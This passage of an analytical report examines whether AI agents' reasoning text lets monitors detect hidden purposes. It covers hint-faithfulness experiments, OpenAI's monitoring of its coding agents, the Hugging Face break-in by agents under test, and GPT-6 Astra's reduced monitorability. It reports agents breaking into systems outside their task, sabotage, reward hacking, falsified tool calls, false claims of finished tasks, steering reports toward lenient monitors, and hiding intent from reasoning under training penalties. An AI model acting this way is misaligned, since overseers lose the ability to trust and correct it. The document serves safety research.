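The first is the share of cases flagged by the monitor among those with the property, and the second is the share not flagged among those without it. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flags half of cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that is right on 99 per cent of both kinds of case scores about 0.98. The score does not depend on how common the property is. In the example above, the monitor that reads the text scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the one that always answers "ticket only" scores 0.

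GPT-5 Thinking monitored the same runs under three conditions. It was given only the actions (tool calls, tool results and final answers), only the reasoning text, or everything. The agents were four OpenAI reasoning models: GPT-5 Thinking, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini. On the tasks that needed no tools, the agents also included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model.

Averaged over the whole suite, the monitor of actions had what Guan and colleagues called middling results. The monitor that saw only reasoning did significantly better, and the monitor that saw everything did best. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments and reports a substantial advantage for reasoning text in almost every setting. Longer reasoning generally made an agent easier to monitor.

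These results call for caution because all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may interpret other OpenAI models' reasoning more easily, and all the agents are now well behind current ones. The advantage of seeing the reasoning text also varies between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least informative reasoning text of the models tested but scored relatively well when the monitor saw only its actions.

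*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found similar variation between tasks in small models that run the same layers several times for each token. Monitoring actions alone was again much weaker than monitoring the reasoning, but on one legal-judgment task, an action monitor scored 96 per cent for the larger model with four loops. For the smaller model, the score on this task fell from 93 per cent with four loops to 32 per cent with eight.

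### Which gains concern intention

Guan and colleagues' suite mixes different kinds of test, so the overall advantage does not show how much reasoning text helps with rules such as the ticket rule.

| Kind of test | Example | What the monitor looks for | Could the actions settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A multiple-choice question comes with a hint | Whether the hint influenced the answer | Not from a single answer |
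| Process | A maths problem has only a few known solutions | Signs that the agent used one of them | Only if the answer shows the working |
| Outcome property | A coding task is impossible, but the agent's code passes the tests | Signs of cheating | Usually |

In the outcome tests, Guan and colleagues made sure that the correct label did not depend on the reasoning text. If the task is impossible and the tests pass, the agent must have cheated, and the cheat is somewhere in the code. A better action monitor could have found it. The reasoning text makes the search easier, which helps a company with millions of logs to check, but it adds no information that is missing from the actions.

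Some of the sabotage tests are closer to questions of intention. In one, the researchers gave an agent a copy of OpenAI's codebase, an ordinary task and a secret malicious one, and the monitor had to spot the sabotage without seeing the secret instruction. A harmful code change can look like an honest mistake, so a monitor that saw only actions might find the change and still misjudge it. The monitors also often flagged agents that attempted the malicious task and failed. These flags counted as false alarms until the researchers filtered out some of the cases, but they would have been correct under a rule against attempting sabotage.

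Intervention tests come closest to the ticket rule. Suppose a question includes a note saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and the agent answers D. It might have followed the hint or solved the problem, but its answer would be the same either way. More realistic tests used the same design. One compared the agent's diagnoses with and without the patient's own guess at what was wrong. Another checked whether a stored memory of the user's gender changed the agent's advice on subjects such as personal finance.

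The researchers could not label individual answers in these tests either, so they compared groups. In their worked example, the agent guesses among four options when it has no hint and so picks D 25 per cent of the time. With the hint, it follows the professor 80 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85 per cent of cases. The hint therefore accounts for at least

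(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 71 per cent

of the D answers. The true share is 0.8 / 0.85, or about 94 per cent, but an experimenter who sees only the answers cannot know this. Guan and colleagues give a monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 71 per cent. In this example, a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full marks. The test is more exact when the agent would hardly ever give the hinted answer unprompted.

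Even with this allowance, reasoning text did not always reveal the influence. In a test called Scruples, the agent judged whether someone in a real-life story had behaved badly, and in some versions the user gave an opinion first. The test checked whether a monitor could tell when the agent was just agreeing with the user, and OpenAI reports very low monitorability. Neither agreeing with a user nor reading a record with an extra purpose in mind requires elaborate reasoning.

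In a similar case among the outcome tests, researchers gave agents tasks with broken tools or missing information, and some agents claimed to have finished anyway. This was the only outcome test in which Guan and colleagues found breaches that the monitor really missed. They suggest that the agent did not need to reason to tell such a simple lie.

The shop could try to get more text by asking the agent questions. Guan and colleagues asked the agent follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had made meaningful use of the hint. Monitors did better when they read the reasoning the agent wrote before its reply, and gained less from the reply alone. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary. After each ticket, the shop could ask its agent whether it had read the record for any other reason, and give the monitor both the reply and the reasoning behind it.

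### The motive for the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI at first reported that the agents had done this to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked.

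The two accounts fit many of the same actions, since an agent that searches private files might be looking for either thing. METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared with each other. It used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The analysing agents tagged 97 of the 100 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. An agent could have several motives, so these counts do not show which mattered most. The analysis also assigned each agent one main motive, which was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent.

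METR did not have time to check the tags carefully and says the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might want records of earlier attempts for the solutions in them or for what they revealed about scoring. Many agents had no clear idea how the break-in would help and hoped to find something useful. METR also found that the AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified.

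The wider circumstances make METR's conclusion more plausible than the tags alone do. Many agents had tasks that could not be completed as intended, and many were already confident of this, so they had little to gain from searching for legitimate solutions. They also had a way to work out the answers the test expected, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained as intended.

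This belief was false, because OpenAI had not set up such a check. An auditor who applied the method of Tschantz and colleagues with an accurate model of the test would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion. In that model, the best plan for passing was to submit the answers already available, and breaking into another company served no purpose. The auditor could understand the attack as a way to pass the test only if they knew what the agents believed about the scorer.

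The agents' reasoning text revealed this belief, but so did their messages to each other, which are part of the action trace. METR used both sources, so its investigation doesn't show how much the messages alone would have revealed. Most agents don't explain themselves to hundreds of other agents. When an agent works alone, like the one at the support desk, such a belief may appear only in its reasoning text.

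The reasoning text also helped with a simpler question about belief, namely whether the agents knew they were exceeding their task. METR scanned 10 to 30 transcripts and found strong evidence that the agents often knew. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about reward hacking in METR's own evaluations, where the reasoning text indicated that models knew the user would not want them to cheat and cheated anyway.

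The actions alone were enough to establish that the agents broke a rule against entering systems outside their task. The motive matters more for preventing a repeat. Better protection for the answers would help if the agents wanted the answers, but removing impossible tasks would do more if they wanted to get past a scorer on those tasks.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI also monitors the agents that its own staff use for programming. In 2026 it said that GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, was checking 99.9 per cent of this traffic. The monitor receives the whole conversation, including tool calls and reasoning text, and passes the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

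SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system had monitored tens of millions of runs in five months. No real conversation triggered the highest alert, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many because staff were testing the system. The system checked actions after the agent had taken them, although OpenAI hopes that a faster monitor could eventually check them in advance.

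OpenAI concluded from this that its models can be too eager to get around restrictions while pursuing a user's goal, and said it had seen no evidence of motives beyond the original task, such as self-preservation. An agent like this is the reverse of the one in run B. It wants what the user asked for and breaks a rule about actions to get it, so a monitor that sees only actions could catch many of these cases.

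The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is reassuring about conduct that employees can notice. This is weak evidence that it would catch hidden purposes, because an employee whose agent fixed a bug properly, while having some further aim that it neither wrote down nor acted on, would have had nothing to report.

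## Whether reasoning text reports what produced the action

OpenAI's monitor can catch a hidden purpose only if the agent writes it down, and an alarm is justified only if the agent meant what it wrote. Both conditions depend on whether the reasoning text is faithful, which researchers have been measuring for several years, mostly with exam questions. Their results are easier to apply to the ticket rule if we separate two ways a text can be wrong.

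### Omissions and false reports

Reasoning text can leave out something that drove the action (an omission) or give a reason that did not drive it (a false report).

| Failure | What the agent writes before the read | Why it reads the record | Verdict that may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "I'll look for the duplicate charge." | To find the charge and to prepare a sales pitch | Clearance |
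| False report of a permitted reason | "I'll look for the duplicate charge." | Only to prepare a sales pitch | Clearance |
| False report of a forbidden reason | "I'll see what she buys, for an upgrade offer." | Only to find the charge | Violation |

Omissions from the reasoning text undermine a definite finding that the agent kept the rule, but not a finding that it broke the rule, since a sales purpose that the agent does state can still prove a breach.

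A false report can hide a breach, if the agent gives a permitted reason in place of a forbidden one, or trigger a false accusation, if it does the reverse. The reverse can happen even though an agent has little to gain from confessing to something it didn't do. For example, a model might write about upgrades simply because support staff often do, and then read the record only for the refund.

### The hint experiment

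Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design, which Turpin and others introduced in 2023 using models older than today's reasoning models. *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, a forum post, describes how they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention it in their written reasoning.

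In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarizes their results and repeats the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. For each multiple-choice question, Young's procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
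3. Count the hint as influential if the model changes its answer to the one in the hint.
4. In those cases only, check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

When a hint changes a model's answers, the faithfulness rate is the share of those answers whose reasoning text mentions the hint. If a hint changes 100 answers and the text mentions it in 25, the rate is 25 per cent and the other 75 are omissions.

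Chen and others used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata and an answer from unauthorized access to a system. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25 per cent of the cases where they influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The texts that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

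A model's answer can change for reasons other than the hint. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the right answer, an experimenter could have wrongly concluded that it caused these changes and that the model's reasoning failed to mention it. Chen and others corrected for random guessing, but METR argues that their correction misses cases where the model has already ruled out some of the options. Young's version partly avoids the problem because its hints always point to wrong answers.

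### Whether omission rates have moved

Across the 12 models Young tested, hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was not reliably higher for larger models.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure from Chen and others. Young gives three explanations other than progress: the new hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the judge counted more kinds of statement as acknowledgement.

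The measured rate at which reasoning texts acknowledge a hint depends heavily on how they are scored. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 texts in three ways. A keyword search found acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent. When a panel of three language models also checked the texts that the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6 per cent. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided that the answer depended on the hint in 69.7 per cent. The difference varied with the kind of hint.

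| Hint | Keyword search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Nearly every text influenced by the professor's opinion mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified the arguments in almost half of them as not relying on that opinion. Such a text might mention the professor's view but give other reasons for the same answer.

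The stricter count applies to the ticket rule, because *stated* requires the agent to commit to another purpose, not just mention one.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that an omission doesn't by itself make a text unfaithful, because any short account of a network's computation must leave things out. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the texts that had failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed more computation.

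This is a good reason not to call a model dishonest for leaving out a hint, but it doesn't justify the clearance verdict, which requires the text to mention any purpose the agent had other than the ticket. More computing might show what the agent could have written, but the monitor has only the text that came before this read.

The monitor should at least read the agent's reasoning, not just its replies. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced, from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4 per cent, the model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning; in 0.5 per cent, only in its final answer; and in 11.8 per cent, in neither. A final answer may omit the hint just because it is short, so the gap isn't necessarily a sign of concealment. But a monitor that read only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

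The evidence on the most capable models is patchier. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, another forum post, compared how often models followed a simple hint with how often they concealed it when they did. GPT-5.5 concealed it most, although it followed the hint only moderately often. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what the leading developers publish. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that its reasoning text is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports.

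These results show that omissions remain common enough to matter. Even DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most faithful of the models Young tested, left out about one influential hint in ten. The results do not establish a general rise or fall in omission rates since 2025, because the developers use different tests. Davies and Bearman also point out that outsiders cannot reproduce the scores without the raw reasoning text.

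### Hints that take work to use

METR argues, in reply to the Anthropic research, that these hints are too easy. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing any reasoning, so it does not need to mention the hint. This argument applies the distinction between necessity and propensity to a single answer. METR therefore made the hints harder to decode and checked whether the reasoning text became more informative.

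The researchers first replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, which a model can hardly guess. They kept only problems that the model had failed all ten times it tried them, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. They wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Another was an email exchange in which the reader had to solve a riddle about a donkey eating pasta and add four.

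For each hint, they estimated how likely the model was to decode it without writing any reasoning. If the probability was 1 per cent or less, they classed the hint as requiring reasoning text. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

METR used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the reasoning text to acknowledge the hint. The relaxed one also accepts text that shows every major step from the hint to the answer. In METR's example, the hint is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2 and then adds 7. The claim about the dream is false, because the calculation came from the hint. The text fails the strict test but passes the relaxed one, since a reader can follow the whole calculation.

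The models were unreliable under the strict definition, even with difficult hints, but under the relaxed definition they almost never failed when the hint required reasoning. In 21,272 such runs, METR found three in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the hint, and it was not sure the model had used the hint in those three.

METR also used OpenAI's o3 to build a detector that judged whether the model had really solved the problem. The detector read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the hint. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a hint and correctly passed 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. Even when the hint was easy enough for the model to use without writing out any reasoning, it caught about 99 per cent of the runs that used one.

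So a text can omit its main cause and still contain evidence of it. This is probably because the problems were too hard for the models, so when a model got the right answer from a hint, its text contained no real solution. A monitor could catch some breaches of the ticket rule in the same way, because an agent that opens a payment record to answer a question about opening hours will struggle to write a convincing reason. It could not catch run B this way, because the duplicate charge fully explains the read.

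METR similarly warns that reasoning text may not reveal simple behaviour, such as agreeing with a user or taking a job applicant's protected characteristics into account when reviewing a résumé. But it expects the text to be informative about complex behaviour, such as planning sabotage.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Models usually ignored the hints, so the researchers wrote an unnatural prompt that told the models to use them, which may have made the models mention the hints more often. The runs with and without hints also used different problems and prompts, and the detector could have learned from those differences. METR does not claim that the results support confident conclusions about models in real use.

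Which hints require reasoning text also depends on the model. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete a much larger range of tasks without reasoning text. A newer model may be able to use a hint without writing anything, even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write out its steps to use it.

### Reasons that did not drive the action

The hint experiment provides only indirect evidence of false reports. If a model follows the professor and then argues for the answer from physics, the physics argument may be an excuse, or it may have helped produce the answer. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the reasoning text by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, then let the model continue and see whether its answer changes. If cutting the physics argument makes no difference, the model did not need it. Young reports that when Lanham and others tried this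 on Claude models in 2023, the effect of the reasoning on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), by Liu and others, separates three faults that such interventions might detect:

- **Post-hoc reasoning.** The model settles on its answer before or early in the text, and works backwards to an argument for it. This is a false report if the text presents the argument as the reason for the answer.
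- **Internalised reasoning.** The model computes its answer while it writes, but the words do not express that computation. This is an omission.
- **Encoded reasoning.** The words carry the computation in a code, so a reader who does not know the code faces an omission even though the information is there.

Liu and others trained models to have these faults so they could test whether their measures detect them. Researchers therefore know the right answer in these cases, but the tests don't show how often ordinary models develop the same faults.

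There is also evidence of false reports without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin and others, examined written solutions in which a model took a clearly illogical step without admitting it. The researchers tested whether the models could recognize such steps by asking them to grade their own solutions in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged all 13 of its solutions in which people had confirmed such an error. The researchers suggest that the strongest models know that they are being illogical. But out of 69 solutions in all, Claude also flagged 40 without a confirmed error, so it may just have graded harshly.

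Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, compared models' stated reasons with their pattern of choices. They let four models report their own misbehaviour to either an AI or a human monitor, and asked them to explain their choice. Most of the models preferred the AI and said it was more efficient and less of a burden, although the tool descriptions mentioned neither efficiency nor burden.

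The researchers then offered three human monitors with identical descriptions but different titles: junior, senior and lead. The models chose the junior much more often than the senior, and almost never chose the lead. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models were really looking for the most lenient monitor. Efficiency, the stated reason, also fits part of the pattern, since a lead's time is worth more than a junior's. But it does not explain why gpt-oss-120b moved most of its reports from the AI to the junior human. The models gave their reasons in a field of the tool call, not in their reasoning text, so the finding applies most directly to an agent that has to justify an action on a form.

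None of this work measures how often a model falsely reports a forbidden reason, which would make a violation verdict wrong. The hint experiment cannot measure this because it examines only cases in which the hint changed the answer. Researchers could count how often the model writes that it followed the professor when the hint did not change its answer. Until someone measures this for support agents, the assumption that a stated sales purpose is always real will be plausible but untested.

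### Explanations that help predict behaviour

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by Mayne and others, tests this by having other models predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanation. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusion also held when reasoning text replaced the explanations written for users.

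Mostly invented explanations would be unlikely to help this much. But an explanation can predict almost everything an agent does and still omit a purpose. Suppose the support agent explains that it opens payment records whenever a customer reports a wrong charge. This explanation would correctly predict its reads in both runs A and B, because the sales purpose in run B leads to no extra reads.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that models' explanations of themselves are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and that hallucination or a tendency to please the user can produce coherent but misleading reasons. It also criticizes the tests of faithfulness. The same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run is weak evidence either way. If the shop asks its agent after each ticket why it read the record, the shop should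 therefore repeat the question, and should not treat one answer as proof that the agent's reason was proper or improper.

### Explaining an answer and stating a goal

A planted hint is a cause of one answer, whereas the purpose in the ticket rule is a goal that the agent may hold over many steps and use to choose between actions. The experiments cover goals very unevenly.

| Evidence | What drives the behaviour | Does the agent pursue a goal over many steps? |
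|---|---|---|
| Turpin and others, Chen and others, Young | A hint or bias in a question | No |
| METR's difficult hints | A hint, with an instruction to use it | No, although decoding it can take several steps |
| Mayne and others | Whatever decides the model's responses | Not tested |
| Golchin and Wetter | A preference between monitors | No, the preference shows across separate runs |
| Guan and colleagues' sabotage tests | A secret task from the researchers | Yes |
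| METR's Hugging Face investigation | The agents' own approach to a test | Yes, but nobody knows their true motives independently |

An agent with a goal has more chances to mention it than a model has to mention a hint. The agent must choose which records to open, what to note and when to make its offer, and it might write about the goal at any of these points. The monitor's "since" operator would then treat the purpose as present from the first mention onwards. But these chances are not independent. An agent that leaves the goal out once, because the goal needs no thought, may well leave it out every time.

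Stating a goal can also be easier than explaining an answer. A model only has to write down what it is about to try to do, whereas explaining an answer requires it to identify what influenced the answer, which it may have no way to report. Writing the goal down can also help cause the action. "I'll see what she buys so I can offer an upgrade" is partly a plan, and an agent that writes a plan will often follow it. For both reasons, false reports of forbidden goals are less likely than the work on explanations might suggest, but neither reason prevents an agent from omitting a goal.

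*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information can bias a model's choices while each step of its reasoning still sounds plausible, and that this could produce some harmful behaviour but not complex scheming. The sales purpose in run B needs no scheme, so on this account the shop could not rule it out by reading the reasoning text.

The shop could adapt the hint experiment to goals by adding a note to half of its test tickets saying that the sales team welcomes leads. It could then count how many more records the agent opens on those tickets and check the reasoning text before each extra read. If the agent opens a record for a question about opening hours only when the note is present, the note probably caused the read, and reasoning text that doesn't mention sales omits that likely cause.

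This experiment would work for extra reads but not for run B. There, the agent has a duplicate charge to find, so it reads the record whether or not the note is there, and the experiment would never count the case as influenced. The hint experiments have the same limit, because their omission rates cover only factors that changed the answer. One result suggests that omission could be more common for factors that favor the same action as the task. Cornish and Rogers studied DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and, according to Young's summary, found that the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A sales purpose that calls for the same read as the refund resembles a helpful hint, though nobody has tested whether models treat the two alike.

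Tests that give the agent a goal through its prompt have a different bias. METR observed that the more forcefully its researchers told a model to do something, the more often its reasoning mentioned both the instruction and the behaviour. An agent given a secret task by an experimenter is therefore likely to write about that task more than another agent would write about a sales interest it picked up some other way, such as during training.

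## Whether reasoning text stays informative under training

The omission rates in the hint experiments were measured on particular models. A model's tendency to write down what it is about to do comes from training, and further training can weaken it. If the shop's supplier replaces the model every few months, the shop may soon be relying on tests of a model it no longer uses.

### How a penalty can remove the words and keep the purpose

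Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a simple program or another language model. If a developer finds sales purposes in its support agent's reasoning text, it might let the grader read that text and deduct points for such purposes.

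Suppose training gives the agent 1 point for resolving a ticket and also rewards upgrades that customers buy later. Reading the record with a sale in mind earns the agent an extra 0.5 points on average, but the grader deducts 1 point if the reasoning text states a sales purpose.

| Why the agent reads the record | What it writes | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
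| For the ticket only | The ticket | 1 | 1 |
| For the ticket and a sale | Both purposes | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| For the ticket and a sale | The ticket | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Without the penalty, the agent loses nothing by stating its sales purpose, but with the penalty it gets the most reward by keeping the purpose and leaving it out of the text. If the grader's alarms stop, the developer cannot tell from them whether the agent has hidden the purpose or given it up.

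Training of this kind undermines G(other → stated), the assumption the monitor needs to return "satisfied". If the agent still occasionally writes down a sales purpose, that purpose may well be real, so the monitor can still return "violated", though it will have fewer chances to do so.

The outcome also depends on how much the agent needs to write out its reasoning. If it made only a fifth as many sales without writing about them, the behavior in the third row would earn 1.1 points, still more than the first. If it could make no sales without writing about them, that behavior would earn 1 point, and training would not favor it over the first. A penalty is therefore less likely to hide a plan that the agent has to work out in writing than one like the sales purpose in run B, which needs almost no writing.

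Baker and others (2025) studied this problem at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. As the company scaled up reinforcement learning, its agents found reward hacks that were more complex and harder to detect. The only general remedy so far was human review, which would become impractical as the agents' work grew more complex. A model that reads the reasoning text can take over some of the checking, and developers may also want to penalize the agent in training when that model flags its reasoning. Davies and Bearman cite the study for the finding that penalizing particular content in the text pushes a model to hide its bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. The misbehaviour can then continue while the monitor has less evidence of it.

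Guan and colleagues also put direct pressure on the reasoning text during training to see whether their tests would detect the damage. The tests did, but the researchers describe these attempts as simple, so the result doesn't show that the tests would detect more gradual damage.

### Pressure from grading only the output

Reinforcement learning can change the reasoning text even if the grader never reads it. Write x for the ticket, c for the reasoning text and y for what the agent then does and says. Let π be the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, and R(y) the reward, which depends only on y. A standard method adjusts the network in this direction, averaged over many attempts:

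R(y) × [∇ log π(c | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, c)]

Each ∇ term is the change to the network that would make its text more likely. The reward multiplies both terms, so training reinforces or discourages the reasoning as well as the output. Suppose an agent is more likely to mention upgrades to the customer when it has written about them in its reasoning, and the grader deducts points for messages that mention them. Training will then make reasoning about upgrades rarer too.

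A second cause is that the same network writes both the reasoning and the output. An agent that learns never to mention sales to customers may also stop mentioning them in its reasoning.

*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, tests for this spillover in two settings. In the first, a model has to work out whether a new object will activate a detector. It reasons, then outputs an answer with a brief explanation, and loses reward if this output contains the word "detector". If there is spillover, the word should also become rarer in the reasoning text. In the second, the model has to submit a puzzle's solution to a checking program. It can run ordinary commands, so it could look up the correct answer in the program's file.

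The note concludes that training on the output alone can obscure the reasoning. Its experiment is evidence that this spillover is possible. But the experiment involved a ban on one word in an artificial task, so it provides little evidence about how large the effect is when a company trains a frontier model on thousands of ordinary tasks.

### Pressure for brevity and reasoning without text

Reasoning text takes time and computing power to produce, so developers have a reason to reward short reasoning. Guan and colleagues list penalties for length among the reasons to expect monitorability, in their empirical sense, to decline. The evidence for this is indirect. They found that monitors generally get more information from longer texts, but that does not show what a length penalty would do to a particular model. An agent under pressure to be brief would probably first leave out whatever the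 task doesn't require, which in run B would include the sales purpose.

Changes to model architecture could reduce the need to reason in text. Researchers have built models that pass internal states from one step to the next without writing a token, and Davies and Bearman take these models as proof that such reasoning is feasible. They add that competition may push companies towards it because writing out reasoning is inefficient. They also note that no developer has confirmed using it in a frontier model.

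Looped transformers are an intermediate case. They still write reasoning text, but their repeated layers let them do more reasoning between one word and the next, which leaves more room for unwritten steps. Claims about how much harder this would make a frontier agent to monitor rest mostly on argument, because outsiders rarely know enough about the architectures to compare them.

### What more training and longer reasoning did

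Guan and colleagues followed two OpenAI training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1, to test whether ordinary reinforcement learning makes reasoning text less informative. They concluded that it did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of late 2025. This is good evidence that training a model for longer doesn't always reduce monitorability.

However, on some tasks that the models could complete with less reasoning, the reasoning text got shorter during training and monitorability fell. The ticket rule is closer to these tasks than to the average task.

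Guan and colleagues also found that a small model that reasons at length can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and that a monitor learns more from the small model's text. The small model needs more computing power in total, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A company that wanted more informative text could choose to use the extra computing power. Monitors generally did badly when given only short reasoning texts or actions.

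### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less monitorable. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate restrictions and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning text.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an updated version of Guan and colleagues' tests, which OpenAI ran with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor.

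| What the monitor could read | Result for Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text only | Lower at most lengths of text |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths of output |

The reasoning text remained useful. Monitors that could read it still did substantially better than those that saw only actions.

Most of the decline came from shorter texts that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty texts more often. In tests of sabotage and of cheating on impossible coding tasks, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared long texts of similar length.

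In a test where a patient offers a guess at the diagnosis, the guess shifted Astra's answers across many responses, but its reasoning text still gave medical grounds that looked independent of the guess. A monitor of run B faces the same difficulty. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the patient's guess more often than Sol's did. In the hint experiments, when models acknowledged a hint, they mostly did so in their reasoning, so a monitor cannot assume in advance whether the reasoning or the final answer will be more informative.

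Astra's wording could also mislead a labeller. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as normal code restructuring, while Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment. Even so, a labeller checking the ticket rule would have to recognize that "note her product history for context" might be the start of a sales plan.

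### Why Astra's text became less informative

Astra needs reasoning text less than earlier models did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that Astra has a 50% chance of solving a competition maths problem that takes people 30.9 minutes without writing any reasoning. For Sol, the estimate was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

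Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI tested this by telling models to write their reasoning in a certain style, such as using only lower-case letters. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent. OpenAI's earlier article *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had presented the lack of such control as reassuring. A model with this control could more easily leave a purpose out of its reasoning, although control does not by itself make the text unfaithful.

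OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the reasoning caused this change, and quite confident that the architecture did not. It found that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with OpenAI's previous models, and that the increase was associated with the ability to do more without text.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, accepts that greater capability explains part of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. The drop was larger than earlier trends suggested, and OpenAI had previously reported that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning. The commentary suggests that Astra's training data may include accounts of how companies monitor reasoning text. It also says that Astra uses a small amount of looping. Davies and Bearman attribute this claim to press reports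 and note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

What a supplier can do about the decline depends on its cause. If an accident in training caused part of it, OpenAI might reverse that part in a later model. If the decline comes from capability alone, every stronger model will need less text, and the assumption that a hidden purpose shows in the text will get weaker with each release. Guan and colleagues' finding about o3 and GPT-5.1 doesn't show which explanation is right, because Astra's training differed from that of those models in ways outsiders don't know.

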